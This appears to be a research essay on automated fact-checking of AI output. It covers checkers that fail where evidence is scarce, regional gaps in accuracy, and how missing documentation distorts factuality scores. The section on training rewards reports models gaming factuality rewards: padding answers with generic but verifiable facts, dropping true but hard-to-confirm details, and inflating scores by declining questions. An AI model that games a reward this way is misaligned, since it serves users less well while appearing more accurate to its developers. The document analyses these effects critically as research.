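Letting the checker search Google instead of Wikipedia raised its accuracy on GPT-4's Bengali facts from 55.1% to 87.8%. False rejections fell from 44.7% to 10.9% of all facts, while false acceptances rose from 0.2% to 1.3%. Only 2.5% of the facts were false, so the checker accepted about half of the false ones when it used Google. This estimate is based on perhaps 40 false facts out of roughly 1,500, judging by the typical length of GPT-4's Bengali biographies. Gemini Pro's biographies are a better test because they had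 more errors. On those, web search raised the share of false facts that the checker accepted from about 3% to 19%.

Accuracy is a poor measure when nearly every fact is true. A checker that approved everything in GPT-4's Bengali biographies would score 97.5%, above the 87.8% of the checker that searched the web. Accuracy was also misleading when Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write background information from memory and added it to the Wikipedia passages. On GPT-4's Spanish biographies, this gave 91.9% accuracy, slightly better than web search at 89.9%. But the checker accepted almost four-fifths of the false facts, presumably because GPT-4 repeated some of its own mistakes in the background information. In Bengali, where the model's knowledge was thinner, accuracy reached only 71.1%.

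GPT-4 also relied on its memory when it served as the checker. In a sample of 180 cases where it disagreed with human labels based on Wikipedia, it had approved 100 facts that were missing from the evidence but true according to other sources. The test counted these approvals as errors, although they would have been correct answers for a user who wanted to know whether the statements were true. That user would have had no document to confirm them.

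Kim and colleagues use the annotators' internet-based judgments as reference labels, so a true fact that nobody had put online is labeled false. Some of GPT-4's few "false" Bengali facts may therefore be true, in which case the real confirmation rates would be lower than the figures above. The models are also old, but even a newer one can't find market days on a Wikipedia page that doesn't mention them.

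### References that a search could not confirm

Scholarly references are a nearly ideal case for Goldberg's argument. Publishers register most articles, several large databases list them, and searching by title is easy, so a checker should usually find a reference if it is real.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption before using SourceVerify, an automated service, to study how language models recall references. The service looks for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and the registries of document identifiers, then compares the title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Four people rated 288 of the references, giving 301 ratings, and SourceVerify's results matched 94.4% of those ratings. All 17 disagreements were false rejections, in which a rater judged the paper real but SourceVerify could not confirm it.

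SourceVerify confirmed 136 of the 153 references that raters judged real (89%) and none of the other 148. About 10% of the references it failed to confirm were real, so a failed search was much better evidence here than in the Bengali biographies. Only 3% of the references it marked "unverified" were real, compared with 21% of those it sent for human review. A reviewer with limited time could concentrate on the references sent for human review.

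Each of the 17 references also had at least one mistake, such as a wrong year, a missing co-author or an altered title. Whether to call them false rejections depends on the claim being checked. The papers exist, but a strict checker could reasonably have refused to approve the references as the models wrote them.

One of the researchers, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The four other authors did the validation without him, the reported figures exclude his ratings, and the team released the data for others to check. These precautions make the result more credible, though a test by people unconnected to the service would be better.

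Smith and colleagues conclude that false acceptances cannot inflate their scores. Finding none in 148 ratings is good evidence that such errors are rare, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. False rejections are the greater worry for obscure topics. The references were all in English, and OpenAlex is weaker on books and on reports published outside journals. A real report from a district health office may be in none of the databases, and the overall confirmation rate of 89% would not apply to such reports.

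SourceVerify's score is a weighted average in which a matching field counts as +1, a contradicted field as −1 and an unconfirmed field as 0. An unconfirmed year therefore lowers the score of an otherwise correct reference, though only half as much as a contradicted year would.

### What silence does to a factuality score

Few developers know the confirmation rate for the subjects on which they test a model. Without it, they can't tell how much of a low score reflects errors. If m is the measured share of supported claims, the share that is actually true is:

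t = (m − s) ÷ (c − s)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the district, it gives (0.324 − 0.02) ÷ (0.40 − 0.02), or 0.80, which is the correct value. But the result depends heavily on c. If a developer thought the confirmation rate was 50% rather than 40%, the estimate would fall to 63%.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked samples of the claims. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, the page supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did neither for the other 30.5%. The model's accuracy on these claims could therefore be anywhere from about 68%, if all the unsettled claims were false, to nearly 99%, if they were all true.

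If the checker wrongly confirms 2% of false claims, a score of 68.4% could mean that 75% of the claims are true, if it confirms 90% of true claims, or that 91% are true, if it confirms 75%. Saeed and Razniewski did not measure how often the checker confirms true claims. They compare the 68.4% with the model's score of about 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and argue that fixed sets of questions give too favourable a picture. Nearly all of the gap consists of claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts, so the gap is not evidence of more errors, though their argument may still be right.

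Wikipedia had pages for only 56.7% of the subjects that gpt-5-mini chose. For the others, the checker searched 133 selected websites, including government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. Where that search found usable evidence, the evidence supported 57.6% of the claims. The lower figure could reflect weaker knowledge, weaker evidence or both. The checker searched by the subject's name rather than by claim and read at most three pages, so it could easily miss a detail on one of the listed sites. Restricting the search to trusted sites reduces spurious support, but it also excludes sources such as a railway enthusiast's page or a regional newspaper that might confirm a fact about a market town.

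The share of claims found unsupported depends on which program checks them, even when the evidence is the same. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested whether users' comments supported the claims made by Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers. Of 2,000 claims, a small specialised checker called MiniCheck found 28.8% unsupported, while a language-model judge found 11.0% unsupported. Only 8.7% were found unsupported by both. For comments that the tool had retrieved but not shown to the user, the two checkers' agreement was barely better than chance. Both found the most unsupported claims in finance, so the ranking of subjects may be more trustworthy than the rates, although it still reflects both the tool's errors and differences in the evidence.

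Thin coverage also makes it harder to compare models. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%. The checker would score them nearly 9 points apart in the city but less than 4 points apart in the district. Random variation could hide a difference that small, and a model that avoids details the checker can't confirm could outscore a more accurate one.

Some developers deliberately count unsupported claims against a model. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests how models answer questions when the supplied knowledge covers only some parts of the question. A claim that goes beyond that knowledge counts against the model even if it is true or hedged. The model may leave out the uncovered parts or say it doesn't know. This standard makes sense for an assistant that should answer only from a company's own documents. The result measures groundedness and shouldn't be read as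 the share of statements that are false.

### When the score becomes a training reward

A misleading score does more damage when developers train a model to maximise it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each a reward, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the program rewards supported claims, the model can raise its reward by making fewer errors or by avoiding true statements that the program can't confirm.

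Consider a simple reward, S ÷ (T + 1), where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that the search supports. Suppose the chatbot has corrected the date of the town's railway station to 1921, so that every claim in its answer is true. It could then write any of three answers:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full answer, including the cattle market | 7 | 4 | 0.50 |
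| The same answer without the market | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| General remarks about rivers and farming instead of the market | 7 | 7 | 0.88 |

All three answers are true. The full one would be the most useful to someone planning a visit, but it receives the lowest reward. Training on this signal would teach the model to leave out the market or replace it with something nobody needs to look up.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a reward that gives 1 for each correct claim and subtracts a small fixed penalty for every claim, which discourages models from adding many doubtful ones. If a search decides what counts as correct, a claim is worth including only when its chance of being confirmed exceeds the penalty. Suppose the model is 95% sure that the market takes place on Thursdays. With a confirmation rate of 0.22, the chance of being confirmed is about 0.21, so with a penalty of 0.3 per claim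 the model would do better to leave the claim out. A claim about a city that it is equally sure of, with a confirmation rate of 0.9, would have a chance of about 0.86 and would be worth including.

Models have exploited such rewards in experiments. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at Meta. Their checker was a faster version of VeriScore, which extracts verifiable claims and checks them against Google results. In an early run, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and continued with a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer received a high reward. Wildes is not obscure, since he defended John Lennon against deportation, but the answer shows that a model can learn to give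 facts about a person's field when facts about the person are harder to produce.

The team then compared several versions of the reward on six sets of prompts. A separate language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each trained model's answers were better than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

| Training reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
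|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Supported share and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Supported share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding both the share and the number of supported claims produced the best factuality figures and the worst answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. A reward for relevance largely solved that problem. In the example, such a reward would discourage the remarks about rivers and farming, but it would not make the market any easier to confirm, so an answer that leaves the market out would still score higher than the full one.

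*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a different model, Qwen3-8B. Training it with a VeriScore reward cut its average hallucination rate in long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The trained model tended to replace informative details with high-level statements that were trivially true.

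Their alternative reward gives 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise. It reduced hallucinations further, to 37.5%, and the AlpacaEval score barely changed, at 53.9. This reward applies the "pass unless refuted" policy, so it does not penalise the model for mentioning the real market or for inventing one. The model still learned to give short, uninformative answers when the researchers loosened the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

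Chen, Asai and colleagues also discarded every training prompt for which they found fewer than three documents, since sparse evidence is often too weak to verify an answer. That avoids many unreliable rewards, but it also removes most questions about places like the market town. The model then has to apply what it learned on well-documented subjects to poorly documented ones, and they do not test how well it does this.

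In biographies, the new reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The researchers interpret this as the model dropping what it was unsure of and keeping what it knew. But the evaluation counted a claim as correct only if retrieved text supported it, so some of the roughly 16 claims that disappeared from each biography may have been true but undocumented. We can't tell from these figures how many.

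Such gains may be smaller than reported. In a reproduction study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods for training models to be factual, including the Meta one, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any. When they trained the same Llama model with each method, none improved significantly on the original model, with two exceptions on long answers. Changing the evidence source or the language-model judge moved the scores more than any training method did.

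Their version of the Meta method used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. It does confirm that the reward can be exploited, since 36% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers. Another method, KnowRL, appeared to improve on SimpleQA partly because its published model declined most of the questions and the metric excluded refusals.

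Developers can also avoid searching during training by preparing a checklist of facts beforehand. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for agreeing with a checklist of verified facts that the original model already knew. A true fact about the market would presumably still earn nothing if no evidence for it was available when the checklist was made.

None of these training studies reports results by country or by how well a subject is documented. The loss of true local detail is therefore an inference from how the rewards work and from the vagueness researchers observed on general prompts. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model about poorly documented towns before and after training, and having residents count the true statements that disappeared.

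## How automated fact-checking performs across regions

If thin coverage limits a fact-checker, the checker should do worse on claims from regions with less written about them. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested this with 600 short statements from news articles, 100 from each of six regions. Half of the statements were true. They count Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South, and North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, though they acknowledge that the Northern group includes some Southern countries.

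### Three ways to check 600 statements

Most of the statements come from a dataset that Mirza, Coelho and colleagues introduced in *Global-Liar* (2024). The false ones are claims that the news agency AFP had debunked, and the true ones come from highly ranked newspapers in each region. For the 2025 study, the team replaced 48 statements whose articles were inaccessible or very short. All the statements date from April 2017 to September 2023, before the tested models' training cutoffs.

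The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Each had to answer "true", "false" or "unclear", without explanation, under three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the statement. In the second, it worked as an agent that could choose which Wikipedia pages and sections to open, in up to 15 steps. In the third, it received the article the statement came from, which was a newspaper report for a true statement and AFP's fact-check for a false one. The program cut long texts off at about 2,000 characters. The table gives accuracy without documents and with Wikipedia.

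| Region | GPT-4o, no documents | GPT-4o, Wikipedia | Claude, no documents | Claude, Wikipedia | Llama, no documents | Llama, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43% | 19% | 66% | 24% | 67% | 58% |
| Latin America | 60% | 25% | 82% | 40% | 83% | 82% |
| Middle East | 63% | 26% | 85% | 38% | 76% | 76% |
| Asia-Pacific | 73% | 42% | 87% | 46% | 84% | 85% |
| Europe | 76% | 33% | 92% | 69% | 87% | 87% |
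| North America | 75% | 52% | 97% | 74% | 96% | 93% |

Africa has the lowest score in every column, and North America has the highest in all but one. When the models received the correct article, every region scored 97% or more.

Access to Wikipedia lowered overall accuracy from 65.0% to 32.8% for GPT-4o, from 84.8% to 48.5% for Claude and from 82.2% to 80.2% for Llama. Coelho and colleagues point out that GPT-4o and Claude did worse with Wikipedia than random guessing between true and false. That comparison is a little unfair, because the models could also answer "unclear".

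### Whether Wikipedia widened the gap

Coelho and colleagues conclude that the gap between North and South grew when the models used Wikipedia. Claude's gap clearly grew, from 14.3 to 29.0 percentage points. Llama's rose from 13.7 to 16.3 points, a change of eight statements that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of that change came from Africa. GPT-4o's gap hardly changed, from 19.3 to 19.0 points.

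With Wikipedia, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on both Northern and Southern statements. The relative gap grew because the South started from a lower score. GPT-4o was 1.35 times as accurate on Northern statements as on Southern ones without documents, and 1.81 times as accurate with Wikipedia. The study's headline figure, that accuracy was 29.5% higher for the North on average, is also relative, since it averages nine such ratios, one for each model and condition. The average difference is about 13 percentage points.

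The team also fitted a logistic regression to estimate how region, language model and condition each affect the chance of a correct verdict. Accuracy was significantly lower for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East than for Asia-Pacific. But the team assumed that each region's effect was the same in all three conditions, so the regression can't show whether Wikipedia widened the gap. They also treated the nine verdicts on each statement as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

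The regional labels are only a rough guide to what a statement is about. For example, the team's Europe category includes a false statement that Boris Johnson and Mike Pompeo supported Biafra's secession from Nigeria. To check it, the agent opened pages on both politicians and on Biafra. If many statements cross regions like this, the real difference between well-documented and poorly documented subjects could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

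### Wrong verdicts and "unclear" ones

The accuracy figures count "unclear" verdicts as wrong, so the next table shows them separately from firm errors, in which the model called a true statement false or a false one true.

| Model and condition | Correct | Firm errors | Unclear | Share of firm verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no documents | 390 | 26 | 184 | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 197 | 7 | 396 | 96.6% |
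| Claude, no documents | 509 | 42 | 49 | 92.4% |
| Claude, Wikipedia | 291 | 24 | 285 | 92.4% |
| Llama, no documents | 493 | 100 | 7 | 83.1% |
| Llama, Wikipedia | 481 | 95 | 24 | 83.5% |

With Wikipedia, GPT-4o gave far fewer incorrect firm verdicts and more than twice as many "unclear" ones. Its accuracy was lower because it left more statements undecided, not because its firm verdicts were less reliable. Claude's results changed in the same direction. Llama's results changed little, and about one in six of its firm verdicts were wrong.

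Coelho and colleagues do not break these counts down by region, but the totals give minimum figures for Africa. GPT-4o with Wikipedia failed on 81 of the 100 African statements. It made only seven firm errors across all six regions, so at least 74 of those 81 failures were "unclear" verdicts. At least 52 of Claude's 76 African failures were also "unclear" verdicts. Llama gave only 24 "unclear" verdicts in total, so at least 18 of its 42 African failures were firm errors. A user asking about Africa would mostly have got no answer from GPT-4o, and a fair number of wrong answers from Llama.

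How much harm "unclear" verdicts do depends on the policy for unsettled claims. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o confirmed 84 of the 300 true statements, compared with 220 when it had no documents. Under "block unless supported", it would withhold 216 true statements and let through 4 false ones with Wikipedia, compared with 80 and 21 without documents. Wikipedia would therefore prevent 17 false acceptances under this policy but add 136 false rejections. Under "pass unless refuted", the model would withhold 3 true statements and let through 187 false ones with Wikipedia, compared with 5 and 130 without documents.

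An agent can reach a correct verdict without finding evidence. For example, GPT-4o checked a false statement about quotes in which Vladimir Putin supposedly criticised rich Africans. It looked on Putin's page for sections called "Controversies" and "Racism and xenophobia", which did not exist. It then opened the section on his public image, which began with a remark by the director of a Russian polling organisation, and answered "false". The model probably relied on its own knowledge or on how the claim sounded.

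Caution can also affect regions unequally when no search is involved. In an earlier experiment, Mirza and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 300 statements, 50 per region. The June version accepted fewer false statements (21, down from 27), but it answered "unclear" to 42 true ones, up from 9. Accuracy fell from 64% to 48% on African statements and from 96% to 88% on North American ones. It did not change for the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, so the pattern was not a simple North-South divide.

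The model can correctly judge some of the statements it labels "unclear." When Mirza and colleagues made the March version choose between true and false, it scored 78 out of 100 on F1 for the statements it would otherwise have called unclear, and 91 for the rest. They still recommend keeping the "unclear" verdict, which seems right for a fact-checker, because users can't tell which forced answers were guesses.

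### The supplied article and the origin of the statements

The scores of 97% and above were achieved under the equivalent of perfect coverage, indexing and retrieval. They do not show that the models could weigh evidence equally well for every region, because the supplied article often contained the answer. Coelho and colleagues chose statements that summarise an article and appear in its top half, often in the headline. The model could therefore usually judge a true statement by finding nearly the same sentence in the article, and a false one by reading AFP's conclusion.

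This still suggests that a model has little trouble confirming a claim about Africa when given a clear page on exactly that claim, and that the regional gap comes mainly from missing documents, search failures, or evidence that is harder to interpret. But few claims have such a page. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites an estimate of about 110,000 fact-checks a year by more than 400 organisations worldwide, and the town's cattle market is unlikely to be the subject of one.

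The different origins of the true and false statements are a more serious weakness. Researchers mix sources because fact-checkers rarely publish articles about claims that turn out to be true, so a balanced test needs true statements from somewhere else. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sampled 214,646 fact-checked claims from 2019 to 2024, of which fact-checkers had rated 76.3% false and 4.3% true.

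Newspaper sentences and viral rumours tend to differ in style, so a model can do well by recognising the style. Mirza and colleagues found that the GPT models very rarely called a true statement false, and they think this is because the newspaper articles were already in the training data. If the training data included more of the North American newspapers than of the African ones, part of the regional gap would come from that difference, which is a real inequality but unrelated to search.

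Relying on Wikipedia also made the task hard for every region. An encyclopedia leaves out most daily news and seldom records that a rumour was false, which may be why GPT-4o reached only 52% even on North American statements. An agent that could search newspapers would probably have done better, as the Bengali biographies suggest. Current agents also search more widely, and they reason before they answer, which the one-word format did not allow. The regional ranking is therefore better evidence about today's checkers than the scores are.

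### Fake-news detectors that rely on wording

Some older fact-checking programs don't search but learn which words are typical of real and fake news. What they learn in one region can mislead them in another. Mandava, Deepak P and Bhadra (2025), in *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, trained one such program, FNDNet, on a widely used dataset of Northern news and tested it on Indian news, then did the reverse.

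| Training data | Test data | Fake articles caught | Real articles wrongly called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | Indian | 455 of 937 (49%) | 285 of 890 (32%) |
| Indian | Northern | 90 of 937 (10%) | 6 of 890 (1%) |

The detector trained on Northern news was not much better than guessing on Indian news. The one trained on Indian news labeled almost all Northern news as real. Mandava and colleagues attribute the second result to what they call a geo-political veracity gradient: news from the Global South is more likely to be true when it concerns the Global North. They argue that people who pay for fake news usually want to sway opinion close to home, so an Indian publisher has little reason to invent a story about an American candidate. But real Indian news often covers American politics.

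The word counts fit this explanation. "United States" appears in 5.08% of the real Indian articles and 1.23% of the fake ones, and "Britain" appears in 1.34% of the real ones and 0.27% of the fake ones. A program trained on these articles could learn to treat the names of Northern countries, which are common in Northern news, as a sign that an article is real.

The evidence for the gradient is weaker than the evidence that detectors perform poorly when applied to a new region. The "Global South" data is entirely Indian, and it combines general news collections with a collection of fake-news incidents in India. If the fake articles came mainly from that collection, they would mention the United States less often regardless of how accurate foreign news is. The 600 statements have a similar problem, because their true and false items also came from different places.

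When a search finds relevant evidence, a language model can check a claim without relying on how it sounds. If the search finds nothing and the model still has to give a verdict, it may rely on that cue anyway. Llama 3.3 almost never answered "unclear", and it accepted 69 of the 300 false statements even with access to Wikipedia.

### Questions about American counties

None of these scores distinguishes between places within a single country. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested language models on questions about 526 counties in 49 American states. Of the 14,782 questions, 6,120 came from census and other official statistics, 4,662 from local news and 4,000 from local discussion groups on Reddit. A model might have to name the firm a city hired to review its zoning, or give a county's median household income. The models answered questions rather than checked claims, but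 checking claims requires the same kind of local detail.

OpenAI's o3 model wrote the questions from news and Reddit, and a second model filtered them. For non-numerical questions, GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer matched the reference, and agreed with human judges in 96% of 200 sampled cases. Numerical answers had to be within 2% of the official figure. Gao and colleagues tested two models with and without web search.

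| Model | Non-numerical, no search | Non-numerical, with search | Numerical, no search | Numerical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |

On *LocalBench*, search made GPT-4.1 considerably worse on non-numerical questions and better on numerical ones. It helped Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly on non-numerical questions and not at all on numerical ones. The paper's abstract gives a larger gain for Gemini, 13.6 percentage points, but that figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without it. The 5.3-point gain on numerical questions given in the text also matches the gap to Flash.

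Unanswered questions explain only part of GPT-4.1's drop in accuracy with search. It answered every non-numerical question without search but left 7.1% unanswered with it. Even if it would have answered all of those correctly, at least 4.3 of the 11.4 points it lost must have come from wrong answers. Gemini also left more questions unanswered with search, but about 62% of the answers it gave were correct.

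Gao and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in how the two models process what they retrieve. However, each model used its own company's search tool, so the tools could be responsible instead. Many of the answers were also hard to find. The questions draw on small news outlets and forum threads, which search engines index incompletely, and the news articles date from 2020 and 2021, so some may no longer be online.

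The counties include rural, suburban and urban ones, but Gao and colleagues do not give separate scores for them, so the results don't show whether search fails more often in a rural county in Mississippi than in Chicago. They do show that search can fail on local questions even in the country with the most news articles online.

### Web search and claims from eight regions

A newer experiment lets the checker use the whole web and takes its true and false claims from the same places. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected claims from fact-checking sources in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. The test set had 440 requests for articles based on false claims and 400 for articles based on true ones, all translated into eight languages. A good system should write the true articles and refuse to write the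 false ones.

The checker turned each request into a search query, retrieved five web documents, removed sources it considered unreliable, and labelled the claim "factual" or "non-factual". It was most accurate on claims about the United States. For most other regions, it did best when searching in the local language, such as Nepali for claims from Nepal and Farsi for claims from Iran. Accuracy in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little text online, was low for every region.

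Adding the search reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%, but it also stopped the system from writing many true ones. Without the search, the system had written nearly all of the true articles. Khan and colleagues call this "over-skepticism" and think the checker tended to reject a claim whenever five documents did not clearly confirm it. The checker had no "not enough evidence" verdict, so it could judge a claim false just because of a gap in the documents. GPT-4o had answered "unclear" in such cases, which at least lets the user know that the claim might be true.

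The true and false claims came from similar sources, so writing style is a less likely explanation for this result than for that of Coelho and colleagues. But the tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which were already old in 2026, and a different search service might have found more evidence. The search service matters because language models don't always use the local evidence that exists. According to the full title of *Web search in Latin America* (2026), they use "less local and diverse news than search engines".

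### What newer models change

Other tests from 2026 gave mixed results on whether retrieved evidence helps. In *CommunityFact* (2026), a multilingual test of claims circulating online, retrieved evidence produced the largest and most consistent gains. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), it helped on one set of claims but hurt on another set about climate science. When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with the correct ones, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

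The age of the claims probably explains some of the disagreement. *CommunityFact* uses claims that are newer than the models' training data and often concern recent or local events, so a model without search has little relevant information. The 600 statements of Coelho and colleagues were all older than the end of the training data, which could already cover many of them. Their result that Wikipedia lowers accuracy is therefore not a good reason to check new local claims without a search. Neither 2026 test breaks down its results by region.

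Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, compare regions and include a more recent model, GPT-5. They asked six models multiple-choice questions about 2,135 companies from 15 stock-market indices, with and without the opening paragraph of the company's Wikipedia page. To see which markets benefited from the paragraph, they grouped them by how well each model had done without it. The table covers only questions for which the paragraph contained the answer.

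| Question and model | Markets the model knew least | Markets the model knew best |
|---|---|---|
| Founding year, Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 85% |
| Founding year, GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| Headquarters, Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 98% |
| Headquarters, GPT-5 | 88% | 99% |

Havaldar and Santus conclude that better models raise every market's score without removing the inequality between markets. That fits most of their results, but not GPT-5 on founding years, where every group scored 97% or more. GPT-5's gap on headquarters is also uncertain, because the 88% has a margin of 12 points. Claude's 21% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it may reflect a problem with the test as well as poor reading. The GPT-5 figures are encouraging for automated checking because they suggest that reading, the last factor in the confirmation rate, can become nearly equal across markets when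 the evidence is short and clear.

In the same study, the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia page left out the headquarters city for 73% of the Ghanaian companies and 19% of those in the American S&P 500 index. The figure for Australia was 63%, so the gap does not simply follow national wealth. A checker could find some of these cities further down the page or on the company's website, but it would need to search again.

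Evidence is also harder for models to read in some languages. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave models 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian, along with evidence that ranged from complete to badly damaged. Damaged evidence reduced accuracy more in the languages with less training text. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English removed much but not all of the difference. All four are European languages with established newspapers, so the test probably understates the problem for a language such as Igbo. *AfrIFact* (2026) provides more than 18,000 claims in ten African languages and English, with separate tasks for finding documents, extracting evidence and judging claims, so researchers can see at which step a checker fails.

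## Why models err most where evidence is scarce

The number of false claims that reach a user depends on how many the model makes and how many the checker catches. When few documents cover a subject, the model tends to know little about it and the checker tends to find little evidence, because both draw on much the same material.

### A scaling law for recall

Smith and colleagues, whose validation of SourceVerify appeared earlier, used the service to measure how well language models recall scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from energy, with about 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. SourceVerify scored the authenticity of the models' 8,913 references, and a language model judged their relevance (1 for yes, 0.5 for partly, 0 for no). They multiplied the two scores to measure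 quality.

The team then fitted a curve to 16 of the models, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training):

quality = σ(1.48 log P + 0.46 log S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and logarithms are base 10. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P has to be in billions because raw parameter counts would give every model a nearly perfect score on every topic.

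There are about 1,200,000 works on climate change. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the sum in brackets for this topic is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, which gives a quality of 0.58. For rural school-dropout prevention, the middle term falls to 0.69, so the sum is −1.77 and the quality is 0.15. The table gives the same calculation for two other model sizes, along with the number of works a topic would need for a quality of 0.5.

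| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school-dropout prevention | Works needed for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | about 240 million |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | about 780 |

In this formula, having ten times as many works on a topic helps a model about as much as doubling its number of parameters. A model would need roughly 26 times as many parameters to do as well on the rural topic as it does on climate change.

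The curve explains 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size, scored 0.05. Quality rose with the number of works for 37 of the 38 models, which include those whose makers don't disclose their size.

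DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest overall quality. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school-dropout prevention. But each of those scores is based on at most ten references, and across the 24 topics its quality barely correlated with the number of works on a topic (0.02). The best models may now be at a disadvantage only on the rarest topics.

### Signal and noise

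Smith and colleagues explain the curve with an idea called superposition. A network has to store more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the vectors that represent the facts overlap. When the model retrieves fact i, it gets that fact's own signal plus interference from all the others:

readout = vᵢ · vᵢ + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ

If the vectors are close to random and have N dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1 ÷ √N, which is 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. In this account, a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the noise from these overlaps. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less noise, and a fact that appears more often in the training text has a stronger signal. Recall depends on the ratio of signal to noise, so the two effects multiply and their logarithms add, which gives the sum inside the formula.

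The references that the models got right fit this account. Those from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those from the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models thus recall less famous papers, which presumably appear less often in training text. This doesn't prove the mechanism, though. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic function because it is convenient and bounded, and they say their data are consistent with the curve but don't rule out others.

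When the signal is too weak, models produce common material instead. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for first authors across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. Invented facts about the market town would probably be common ones too. A weekly cattle market and a station that opened in 1911 are ordinary details for such a place, so a reader could not spot a false detail by its wording.

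### How far the law applies

The study is correlational and covers only references, and only in English. The team could not see a model's training data or vary how often a topic appeared in it, so they used the OpenAlex count as a stand-in for that frequency. Earlier work by Kandpal and colleagues, which the team cites, supports the link more directly. It found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the subject.

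Some features of the test may exaggerate the effect of rarity. A model asked for ten papers on climate change can choose the ones it recalls most reliably from more than a million, while a model asked about rural school dropout has only 32 to choose from. That count comes from a search of titles and abstracts, which probably misses works that describe the subject in other words. If SourceVerify wrongly rejects obscure references more often, that would also lower the measured quality for rare topics. References on narrow topics are also more likely to be only partly relevant, but counting those as fully relevant hardly changed the fit.

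The coefficients therefore shouldn't be applied to market days or election results. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and tests that compare places mostly show the same direction.

### Recall by country and city

WorldBench (2024), by Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, was an early test of this kind, which asked models for the same economic and social statistics about many countries. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) reports that WorldBench found consistent gaps between countries in Sub-Saharan Africa and those in North America.

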